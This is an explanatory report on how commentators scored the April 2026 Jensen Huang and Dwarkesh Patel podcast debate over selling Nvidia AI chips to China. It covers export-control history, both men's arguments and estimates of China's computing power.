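# How Commentators Scored the Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel Debate on Chip Exports to China

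## What did Huang and Patel argue about?

On 15 April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview of about an hour and 43 minutes with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run much of the world's AI. From 57:36 to 1:35:06 they argued over whether the United States should let companies such as Nvidia sell AI chips to China. Huang wanted to sell more chips there, and Patel argued the case against. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called this the part "everyone is talking about". Over the next two weeks several commentators published assessments of who had argued better, and most found Huang's case weak.

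Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for PC games. The company turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia was the world's largest company by the week of the interview, according to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (2026). Huang resigned in November 2026, but on the 23rd Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him.

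Patel is known for long interviews in which he tries to draw his guests out rather than trap them. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) notes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that Patel rarely debates his guests. He did debate Huang, but he did not present the position he argued as his own. In Patel's transcript, *Jensen Huang*, he opens the China segment by saying that he does not know whether selling the chips is good or bad, but "I like to play devil's advocate against my guests". He had earlier played devil's advocate from the other side with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who supports export controls. The arguments attributed to Patel below are therefore the ones he made in the interview, and may not reflect what he believes.

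### The technical terms

Compute is the computing power available for AI, which depends on how many chips there are and how fast each one is. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, running at full speed for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand chips of half the speed reach the same total. When Patel pointed out that Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's, Huang relied on this arithmetic and replied, "They use twice as many." Real chips do not run at full speed because they sit idle until data arrives from memory and from other chips, which is why memory and networking came up repeatedly in the exchange.

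Training means building a model, and inference means running the finished model. Compute limits how strong a model a company can train and how many copies of it the company can run at once.

A process node is a generation of chipmaking, such as 7nm or 3nm, and a smaller number usually means faster, more efficient chips. The most advanced nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it is barred from selling them to China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines. Patel described Chinese production as stuck at 7nm while Nvidia moves to 3nm and later to 2nm or 1.6nm. Nvidia's chip generations are, in order, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which was due later in 2026.

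High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits close to an AI chip and feeds it data. Newer versions deliver far more data per second. Huang said China had HBM2, and Patel thought the gap between that and the newest version could be "almost an order of magnitude".

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Huang called it the company's "great treasure", because a developer who writes for CUDA can expect the code to run on several hundred million Nvidia chips already in use. Lock-in means that developers stay on a platform because switching to another is difficult. Huang used the phrase "American tech stack" for the US chips and software that developers use to build AI models and applications.

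### Two kinds of export control

Huang and Patel argued about chip controls, the US limits on selling finished AI chips, such as Nvidia's, to China. The United States also has equipment controls, coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, which limit the sale of the machines that make advanced chips. Smith finds very little disagreement in Washington about the equipment controls, and neither Huang nor Patel proposed lifting them.

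The equipment controls still matter to the debate because the number of good chips China can make depends on the machines it can buy. Patel's claim that China is short of compute rests largely on China's lack of EUV lithography machines.

### The chip rules from October 2022 to April 2026

Both kinds of control took their present shape on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule covering chips and chipmaking equipment. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes a licence requirement for the most advanced computing chips. It also describes controls on chipmaking equipment, with a presumption that licences would be denied for supplies to Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below. The Bureau justified both controls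 on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits, and the Bureau then tightened them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Bureau extended the rule to the A800 and H800, partly by using total processing performance and performance density (performance relative to chip area) as criteria. Nvidia next offered the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a design that suits inference better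 than training. In December 2024 the Bureau put country-wide controls on HBM itself.

US policy reversed several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip licences, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting compute through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. On 9 April the government had told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments as demand fell. In August the administration approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20, and in September they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

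On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger Hopper-generation chip, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The Bureau's rule allowing such sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and was in force when Huang and Patel spoke. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters must also show, among other things, that US customers will not wait longer as a result, and the volume they ship to China and Macau may not exceed half of what they ship to US customers. Stronger chips, such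 as Nvidia's leading Blackwell models, remained under the presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, said that H200 sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument.

Nvidia needs a US licence to sell H200 chips in China, and Beijing must also approve the imports. On 17 March, a month before the interview, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had licences and purchase orders for the H200 and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips, Semafor noted the same day in *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026).

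### Patel's case

Patel began with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier and was withholding from the public because it was good at finding software flaws. He made his points piecemeal, between interruptions. In order, they were as follows.

1. More compute makes for more capable AI. No particular threshold matters; "any marginal compute is helpful", both for training a better model and for running more copies of it.
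2. China has much less compute than the United States. Without EUV its factories are at 7nm, and by some estimates it can produce a tenth of the FLOP that the US has. Leaders at DeepSeek and at Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, have themselves called compute their bottleneck.
3. Sufficiently capable models are offensive cyber tools. By Anthropic's account, Mythos found thousands of severe vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one in OpenBSD, a system whose designers put security first.
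4. The danger grows with the number of copies. A million AI hackers can do more harm than a thousand, and inference compute sets the number.
5. Whoever gets there first gains time to prepare. Because Anthropic reached this level before any Chinese lab, it could hold the model back for a month or so while American companies repaired their software.
6. Chips sold to China add to China's compute. They bring forward the day when a Chinese lab has such a model, and they let it run more copies. Selling them therefore has a security cost.

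Patel repeatedly asked Huang to acknowledge that cost before they weighed it against the benefits. He compared compute to enriched uranium, which has good uses and bad ones. He said the United States has more nuclear weapons than anyone else but still does not want to send enriched uranium abroad.

Patel also doubted the main benefit that Huang claimed. He said that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China without locking the country in, and that Chinese companies went on to build their own. He didn't see much lock-in among AI developers either. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and he saw no reason why Chinese labs couldn't switch in the same way.

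### Huang's case

Huang started from a different picture of what China already has.

1. China has enough compute for the capabilities that worry Patel. Anthropic trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and China has plenty of both. It makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of them.
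2. China can make up for weaker chips. AI work divides among many chips at once, so a country with abundant energy and empty, powered data centres can simply connect more of them. In Huang's words "7nm chips are essentially Hopper", the generation on which labs trained most of today's models. Better algorithms contribute more than better transistors do, and China has half of the world's AI researchers.
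3. Refusing to sell therefore cannot keep China from those capabilities. For denial to work, China would have to have no compute at all.
4. Refusal does cost the United States a market. China is the second-largest computing market in the world and home to half of all AI developers. Without Nvidia there, Chinese chipmakers gain scale, and developers learn to write for Chinese chips instead of for CUDA.
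5. Models run best on the hardware for which their makers optimise them. China is the largest contributor of open models, which anyone can download and run, and today its developers build them on Nvidia's technology. If they move to Huawei, the leading open models will run best on Chinese chips.
6. Open models spread. As countries in the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia adopt them, Chinese hardware and technical standards will follow, and the United States will lose its lead in chips well beyond China.

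Huang's argument rests on his description of AI as a "five-layer cake". Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’ when pressed*, lists the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang wants the United States to win all five. He objected that the chip controls make one layer give up a whole market to benefit another layer, or even "one company", evidently Anthropic.

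Huang did not ask for unlimited sales. He said American labs should hear about Nvidia's newest chips first and have the first chance to buy them, and that "nobody's advocating all or nothing". He asked for "more balanced" regulation but didn't say which chips it should allow. To address cyberattacks, he said American and Chinese researchers, and their governments, should talk and try to agree on what not to use AI for.

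### Where the two cases collide

Huang and Patel agreed on more than their heated exchange suggests. Huang said of the United States that "we should always be first and we should always have more", and he accepted that Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's. Patel described a scenario in which a Chinese lab used Nvidia hardware to reach the next Mythos first and found the holes in American software. Huang replied, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." Patel granted that Huawei had a record year and that several chip companies had gone public.

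Huang and Patel disagreed about how selling Nvidia chips to China would affect its computing power. Patel argued that the chips would add to the compute China would otherwise have, while Huang argued that they would largely replace chips China would make for itself. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in the market if China would do "the same exact thing" without them. Huang saw no conflict: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." He said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program and had a richer ecosystem. But he did not deny that they would add computing power. "Of course we're going to send them compute", he said, and he argued that the United States would benefit from having Chinese developers on its technology.

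They also focused on different periods. Patel was willing to believe that China would eventually out-manufacture everyone, but he based his case on "these few critical years" in which AI models acquire dangerous abilities. Huang replied that if those years were critical, the world's AI models had to be built on the American tech stack during them. Looking a little further ahead, he told Patel that in a few years the United States would want to export its AI technology to India, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia, and that he would like to have the same conversation again then.

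## Who scored the debate, and what verdicts did they reach?

Commentators began scoring the exchange the day after it came out. Most thought Huang lost, but they did not all mean the same thing by that.

Some judged factual accuracy, such as whether China has plenty of the compute needed to train a model like Mythos. Others judged consistency, or whether a speaker's claims could all be true at once. Huang said both that Chinese chips were good enough and that developers would choose Nvidia's because they were better. A critic can call that a contradiction without checking either claim. Persuasiveness depends on whether listeners were convinced. Whether the United States should sell the chips is a separate question, and even a lopsided verdict on the debate doesn't settle it, because people sometimes argue badly for good policies.

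### The longer assessments

Mowshowitz published the first and most thorough assessment on 16 April. He paraphrased each main point of the interview and answered it underneath, as he usually does when reviewing podcasts, and he included the hour on Nvidia's business that almost nobody else discussed. He is fairly kind about that hour, most of which he regards as normal behavior for a chief executive, though he thinks Huang oversold Nvidia's advantages and does not believe his claim that Nvidia allocates scarce chips first come, first served.

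He is scathing about the part on China. He calls the claim that China has all the chips it needs "Obvious Nonsense" and lists positions that he thinks Huang tried to hold at the same time. He finds Huang's arguments both logically poor and unconvincing to an audience. But he credits Huang with one good point, that scaring Americans off everyday AI and software engineering would hurt the country, and he agrees that American and Chinese researchers should talk.

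Mowshowitz starts from what he calls bounded distrust, in which a listener works out which kinds of untruth a speaker will and won't tell, and discounts the speaker's claims accordingly. In his experience, Huang makes self-serving arguments but avoids claims that could be proved false. He thinks Huang mostly did the same in this debate, though "some whoppers" came close to being provably false.

He also discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, though his verdict goes against his financial interest less than it seems to. Mowshowitz argues that Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, in which case the chip controls cost its shareholders little.

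Smith published his assessment on 29 April and covered only the export controls. He refers readers to Mowshowitz for the rest, but warns that he is "very focused on the concept of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Smith mainly tests for coherence. He says Patel's case is coherent, though it relies on a lot of assumptions and is not conclusive, while Huang contradicted himself and dismissed some of Patel's most important points. Smith says he is no AI researcher and can't tell whether many older chips will do the work of fewer new ones, so he asks what would follow if they did. His verdict on Chinese compute is therefore about consistency rather than engineering.

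Smith had also taken a position before the debate, publishing a post in January titled *America's chip export controls are working*. In his article on the debate, he says Huang made some interesting arguments and important points but didn't put them especially well. The publicly readable part doesn't specify which points he liked. It ends just after the second heading, in which Smith accuses Huang of ignoring the success of the equipment controls.

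Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had published *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* there by the start of May. He used Claude to build a website that diagrams the two men's arguments, with a high-school debate mode and a rap battle mode. He concludes that Patel "would have won on substance and speaker points", which debate judges award for delivery. He thinks Huang stretched the truth most about how many chips Chinese factories can make.

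However, Schneider doubts some of the assumptions Huang and Patel shared. He asks whether chip sales are a distraction, since Washington has done so little to close the gaps in its equipment controls, and whether Mythos has made cyberattacks look more decisive in war than they are. A reader could accept his verdict for Patel and still think the two men spent 40 minutes on the less important question.

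Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, treated the interview on 17 April as an off day for a "master of media". He looked at how well Huang defended Nvidia against its two main threats, rival AI chips and the loss of the Chinese market, and found that "his answers fell flat" on both. He took no position on whether the United States should sell the chips, but he thought Huang was at his best when listing what America gains when developers everywhere build on its technology. He also noted that Nvidia's share price did not react.

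*Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips* (Daniel Miessler, 2026) is the shortest and bluntest of these pieces. Miessler accepts that the United States should not want to give up a tech stack to a competitor. But he thinks Huang was far too dismissive of the more immediate worry that the best chips make China more dangerous now, and that Huang simply repeated himself when Patel pressed him on it. Miessler calls Patel and Amodei "completely right" and attributes Huang's failure to take in their concern to Nvidia's business. Miessler's low opinion of Huang's performance largely follows from his view of the policy.

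### Reactions on social media

Mowshowitz ends his review with a selection of other people's posts. In one, Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, objected to one statistic. He called it misleading for Huang to cite China's 60% share of the world's chips, because that figure counts chips, while compute is measured in FLOP.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, wrote that Huang had effectively admitted that his campaign against the controls was about selling more chips and had nothing to do with national security. This is a judgement of Huang's motive, and would not show that anything he said was false, inconsistent or bad policy. Mowshowitz thought reactions of this kind "about one notch too harsh". He was harsher himself by 17 November, after Huang's resignation, when he accused Huang and Nvidia in *Jensen Huang Really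 Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026) of treating the US government as an adversary for years, but he was responding to that month's scandal, not scoring the debate.

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and calls himself an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance quickly. His brief reaction carries weight because he might have been expected to support Huang. He wrote that Huang "mostly fails", and that the interview showed how inconsistent and untested the usual accelerationist talking points are. He did enjoy Huang's defiance, and said the "loser premise" line "goes hard as a phrase".

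### Who took Huang's side?

Few people defended Huang at length, and those who did mostly defended something other than his argument.

The blog post *Adults and children* (2026), dated 26 April, defends Huang's manner. Its author has no doubt that Huang was the adult of the two, and most enjoyed hearing him beat Patel down "when the youngster was advancing simplistic arguments". The author thinks Patel has uncritically accepted a new Cold War logic, and agrees with Huang that American and Chinese researchers need more contact, but is "honestly not sure who's right" on the policy itself.

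Another defence, made by both Kantrowitz and Schneider, is that Huang could not say what he really thought because investors, Beijing and the Trump administration were all listening. Kantrowitz suggests that this kept him from making his strongest case, that exporting Nvidia's technology improves the odds of American values ending up in the world's AI models. A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's review proposed a different unspoken argument, that China has less reason to attack Taiwan if it can buy good chips made there. It is fair to make this allowance when judging Huang as a debater, but it doesn't support his policy unless one of the unspoken arguments is sound, and neither Kantrowitz nor the reader gives evidence for theirs.

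The most ambitious defence of Huang rejects the scoring altogether. Schneider closes his notes with a long passage from teortaxes, a pseudonymous Twitter writer, who concedes that Huang is worse than his critics at building consistent, lawyerly arguments. But teortaxes thinks that Huang, who rose from scrubbing toilets to running Nvidia, is so driven not to lose that he has learned to tell moves that strengthen him from moves that defeat him. Teortaxes therefore considers how Huang sorts them "very important, more than verbally persuasive arguments". This has some merit, since people with excellent judgement often explain it badly. However, Huang's record is much better evidence about what makes Nvidia win than about Patel's question, which was whether a sale that is good for Nvidia is also good for the United States.

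Huang's biographer, Stephen Witt, has a milder explanation for the contradictions. In *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*, David Pogue (2026) published part of an interview he recorded with Witt in late April. Witt, speaking about Huang in general and not this debate, says Huang often contradicts himself. He passes on a friend's explanation that Huang thinks out loud, so a new thought may contradict the last one, and isn't a politician trying to stay on message. If so, the contradictions aren't a sign of bad faith, but they still leave a listener unsure which statement Huang would stand by.

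Mowshowitz says the most serious defence he saw came from Ed Elson, a host of the business podcast *Prof G Markets*. He says only that Elson's metaphors support the opposite conclusion if you think them through. He links to the defence but doesn't quote it, so readers can't judge that claim from the review.

The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives responded to the debate with *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*. Its writer began with "a slight bias" towards Huang's view on China but came away unconvinced. He says geopolitics is largely outside his expertise, and he checks only Huang's remarks on profit margins in detail. Huang had said that rival chips save customers little, because the firms that help design them earn margins of 65% against Nvidia's 70%. He calls this a bit misleading, because Nvidia earns its margin on the whole chip, while the design firms earn theirs on perhaps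 a quarter of the system's cost.

Among the listeners who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, one shareholder came away slightly less certain about the shares and liking Huang slightly less. Others partly backed him. One thought he was completely right that America should not give up the market for open models. Another thought that Patel's case works only if the next few years are unusually critical, and that Huang is right if the contest lasts decades. A third thought Huang came across poorly on China but asked what else he could have said, since he could hardly call for a ban on his own company's sales.

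The trade press was milder. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that Huang nearly lost his composure, but it called his answer on Mythos "fairly nuanced" and devoted most of the article to his reasons. Its readers were divided. One called the restrictions pointless and counterproductive, while several others pointed to the money Huang stood to make.

The table sets out what each writer judged. A dash means that the writer gave no clear judgement of that kind.

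| Writer | Factual accuracy | Consistency | Persuasiveness | Right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, 16 April | Goes claim by claim; finds Huang's account of Chinese compute false | Lists positions Huang cannot hold together | Finds Huang weak in logic and in rhetoric | Against selling |
| Miessler, 16 April | – | – | Huang repeated himself and would not listen | Against selling |
| Kantrowitz, 17 April | – | Notes that "mundane" chips for Mythos undercut the need for Nvidia | Main test; Huang fell flat, with one strong passage | – |
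| *Adults and children*, 26 April | – | – | Huang had good points; Patel was simplistic | Unsure; wants more dialogue |
| Smith, 29 April | Leaves the engineering to others | Main test; Patel coherent, Huang not | Huang put his better points poorly | Had argued in January that the controls work |
| Schneider, ChinaTalk, by 1 May | Huang stretched the truth most on Chinese factories | – | Patel wins on substance and delivery | For controls, above all on equipment |
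| MBI Deep Dives, undated | Finds Huang's comparison of margins misleading | – | Leaned towards Huang, left unconvinced | – |
| Stapp, April | Huang's 60% figure misleads | – | – | – |
| Ball, April | – | Finds accelerationist talking points inconsistent | Huang "mostly fails" | Wants a less one-sided debate |
| Alperovitch, April | – | – | – | – (judges Huang's motive) |

Only Mowshowitz gave all four kinds of verdict. Most of the others judged how well Huang argued, and few tried to check the technical claims that the two men's disagreement depends on.

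### What they made of Patel as an interviewer

Writers who disagreed about much else praised Patel's interviewing. Smith, who also prefers a gentle style, said it easily slips into flattery, but that Patel avoided this by pressing Huang on specific points while giving him room to talk. Stapp and the economist Alex Imas both credited Patel's preparation. Stapp thought an interviewer without technical knowledge would have let the 60% figure go unchallenged, and Imas said someone should have asked Huang these questions months earlier.

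By Schneider's count in ChinaTalk, Huang had been on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began in October 2022, and almost none of the hosts really raised chips or China. Schneider criticizes John Hamre most. Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national-security think tank, asked no direct question about export controls and joked about his own brain scan. The podcaster Lex Fridman's one question on China was how the country had built so many world-class technology companies. Schneider credits the television host Fareed Zakaria with at least asking about the controls.

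He names one podcaster who had asked about chip exports, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and complains that Thompson mostly told Huang how much he agreed. That gives Thompson too little credit. He discussed the controls with Huang in May 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, and returned to what he called "the China question" a month before Patel's interview, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Still, before April Huang had rarely, if ever, faced a host who argued with him about the subject for as long as Patel did.

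Kantrowitz calls the interview a Rorschach test for the tech industry, in which some people saw Huang holding out against "an unnecessarily adversarial interviewer" and others saw him lose his composure over standard, informed questions. Kantrowitz thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle.

The more useful criticisms are about Patel's tactics. Mowshowitz calls him "still the best interviewer out there" but thinks he may have focused too much on the danger of China training a particular model and left out other reasons a country would want more compute, such as economic growth. A listener on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, tired of the circular argument, suggested the Socratic method. Patel could have restated Huang's view as a question, asking whether he believed Nvidia's chips would add nothing because China would make as many itself, and Huang would have had to concede that they would add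 something. Patel did try something similar when he asked why Huang thought Huawei would exactly replace any compute that Nvidia did not ship, and Huang answered that China's chip industry was gigantic. The listener admitted that it is hard to do better in the moment.

Several scorers also thought Patel's position was sincere, though he said only that he was playing devil's advocate. Smith writes that Patel thinks selling the chips is "not a great idea", and Mowshowitz thinks Patel mostly believes what he argued.

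### How far is the sample skewed?

The verdicts collected here lean heavily against Huang, partly because Mowshowitz selected the reactions from Stapp, Alperovitch and Ball. He quotes ten people on the debate, none of whom defends Huang's case. He says that defenders exist and that readers can find them by clicking through, but that he thought their arguments were quite poor. His selection is good evidence of what Huang's critics thought, but almost no evidence of how many people agreed with them.

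The longer assessments are not fully independent either. Smith had read Mowshowitz's review, called it very good and linked to it before giving his own scores. Smith and Schneider had both criticised Huang's position, or the loosening of the controls, before the interview. Their verdicts might still be right, but a reader should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Ball, who wants AI to advance quickly, and the investor at MBI Deep Dives, who started out closer to Huang, deserve more weight because they went against their own leanings. Both concluded that Huang had argued poorly, and neither said that this settled the policy question.

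Ball thinks the problem extends beyond one blogger's selection. He calls AI policy a "monoculture" on export controls, in which young researchers can hardly be taken seriously unless they support them. He regretted Huang's failure because the field needs good arguments from the other side. If he is right, the unanimity is partly due to the professional risk of dissenting. Mowshowitz replies that a debate can look one-sided because it is one-sided. He says he would want to hear good arguments against the controls but hasn't heard any. Counting verdicts can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same count.

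Huang's view also had far more support in Washington than among these writers. The Trump administration had opened the way to H200 sales three months before the interview, for reasons close to his. Thompson had backed that change too, in a Stratechery article whose title included the words "A Good Decision". Nobody in the table writes from China, although much of the argument was about what Chinese labs and chipmakers would do if Nvidia stayed out of the Chinese market.

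## Does China already have enough computing power?

China probably has enough computing power to train one model like Claude Mythos, but it has far too little to match what American companies use for research and for running their models. Mowshowitz and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, both rejected outright Huang's claim that Mythos needed only "mundane" capacity. Evidence published since April gives Huang more support on training than either of them allowed.

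### Counting chips and counting compute

Huang's first piece of evidence was that China makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips, the industry's term for chips from older process nodes, which go into cars, chargers and washing machines. Stapp objected that this share counts chips, not FLOP. Suppose the controller in a washing machine performs 100 million operations per second. Eight million of them would match the peak speed of one Huawei 910C, the AI chip that Patel compared with Nvidia's H200. But nobody could train a model on those controllers, because they lack the memory and the connections. Huang also said that China has "over-capacity" in chipmaking, but a factory with spare room for washing-machine chips can't simply switch to 7nm AI chips. The 60% figure may well be accurate, as Mowshowitz concedes, but it is very weak evidence of how much computing power China has for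 AI.

Analysts get around the problem by converting AI chips into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's best-known Hopper chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%.

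Chinese labs can use more computing power than the 5% figure indicates, because it leaves out smuggled chips and because the labs also rent chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts US sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 9 million are available for anyone to rent. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) says Chinese companies kept close to the American frontier partly by using smuggled chips and renting chips just outside China. He adds that Washington and the American labs moved in November to block both. Nobody has a firm figure for how much computing power Chinese labs got in these ways.

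Late in the argument Huang said that the United States has "100x more" compute than anywhere else. This is impossible on Epoch's figures. Even if American companies owned every chip that Chinese companies don't, they would have only about 19 times as much compute as China. The five largest owners alone have about 14 times China's total. Patel's estimate of a tenth was much closer, though he was talking partly about how much compute China can produce.

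The 100x claim is also hard to reconcile with Huang's own case. If China had a hundredth of America's compute, a shipment equal to 1% of the American stock would double China's. Yet Huang had just told Patel that Huawei could replace whatever Nvidia didn't sell. Mowshowitz says that even a tenfold gap "completely steamrollers" the argument that China doesn't need more compute. That is a little too strong, because a country can be far behind and still have enough compute for a particular job. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, and a very large training run can use fewer than that.

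### Can China "gang up" older chips?

Huang argued that China could make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, which works in principle. In training, each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips exchange results before they all move on to the next step. The table gives published peak figures for three chips, rounded.

| Chip | Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
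|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 8 × 10^14 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 9.9 × 10^14 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 22.5 × 10^14 | 180 GB | 8 TB per second |

Patel said that on FLOP, bandwidth or memory the 910C was "like half to a third" of the H200. The 910C has about 80% of the H200's speed, two thirds of its bandwidth and 90% of its memory, so on these figures he understated the 910C. His ratio fits better if a lab trains in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. This doubles the H200's speed, but the 910C doesn't support it, which leaves the 910C with about 40% of the H200's speed. Huang's remark that 7nm chips are "essentially Hopper" is roughly right for 16-bit arithmetic, where using twice as many chips would more than close the gap.

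Wildeford wrote that Huawei's best chip delivers a third of the performance, evidently meaning a third of Blackwell's, which is about right. Huang and Wildeford can both be correct. China can probably repeat what American labs did on Hopper chips, but by April those labs had moved on to chips nearly three times as fast.

Wildeford estimated that Huawei's chip needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's. China is not short of electricity, so this matters much less than it would in a country that was. At 1.5 kilowatts per 910C, including its share of the servers and networking, 40,000 chips would draw 60 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that a single Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. Huang is right that power would not stop a Chinese lab from using more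 chips.

**Networking.** The chips in a training run wait for one another whenever they exchange data, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 40,000 has about 22 failures a day. One of Huang's better answers to Patel was that "Huawei is a networking company". Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips so closely that they can in effect share memory, compared with 72 in the Nvidia system that Huang mentioned. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips with optical links. But large systems of weaker chips cost more to run and may break more often. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 384-chip system as significantly less cost- and power-efficient, with unclear reliability, "which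 especially matters for giant training systems".

**Memory bandwidth.** Each time a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), its chips have to read through the parameters it is using, so a chip with slow memory is idle much of the time. Patel guessed that the gap between China's memory and the newest could be "almost an order of magnitude". The H200 has 1.5 times the 910C's bandwidth and Blackwell has 2.5 times. Nvidia's Rubin generation has roughly seven times, which is closer to Patel's guess. As Huang said, spreading a model over more chips adds their bandwidths together, although the chips then have more results to exchange. But when Patel said that the most advanced memory needs EUV machines, Huang answered "Not true" and then described how to manage without that memory, not how China could make it.

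Yield is the share of chips from a factory that work. Wildeford says that Huawei's yields are more than 12 times worse than those for Nvidia's chips. This is hard to believe if he means yield in the usual sense. Even if every Nvidia chip worked, Huawei's yield would have to be about 8% or less, which would be extraordinarily low for a chip in mass production. Neither Huawei nor its manufacturer SMIC publishes the real figure. Whatever the figure is, yield limits Huang's argument, because Chinese companies can only combine the chips that manufacturers are able to make.

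### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "Millions", and added that this was "way more than Anthropic has". The first claim is hard to reconcile with outside estimates, and the second repeats the mistake of counting chips instead of compute.

*China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives one of the lowest estimates of China's chip output. It argues that SMIC can make enough processors for Huawei but that China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which limits output in 2026 to 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C class. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so someone counting dies would get 500,000 to 600,000. Huang may also have been thinking of chips that Huawei could build from imported parts. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that Huawei had in principle enough parts for 1.1 million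 910Cs. But Huawei had imported all the memory and obtained the processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, so that stockpile doesn't show how many chips China can keep making by itself.

Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch multiplied the number of Huawei's chips by the performance of each. They concluded in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Inner Mongolia campus, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

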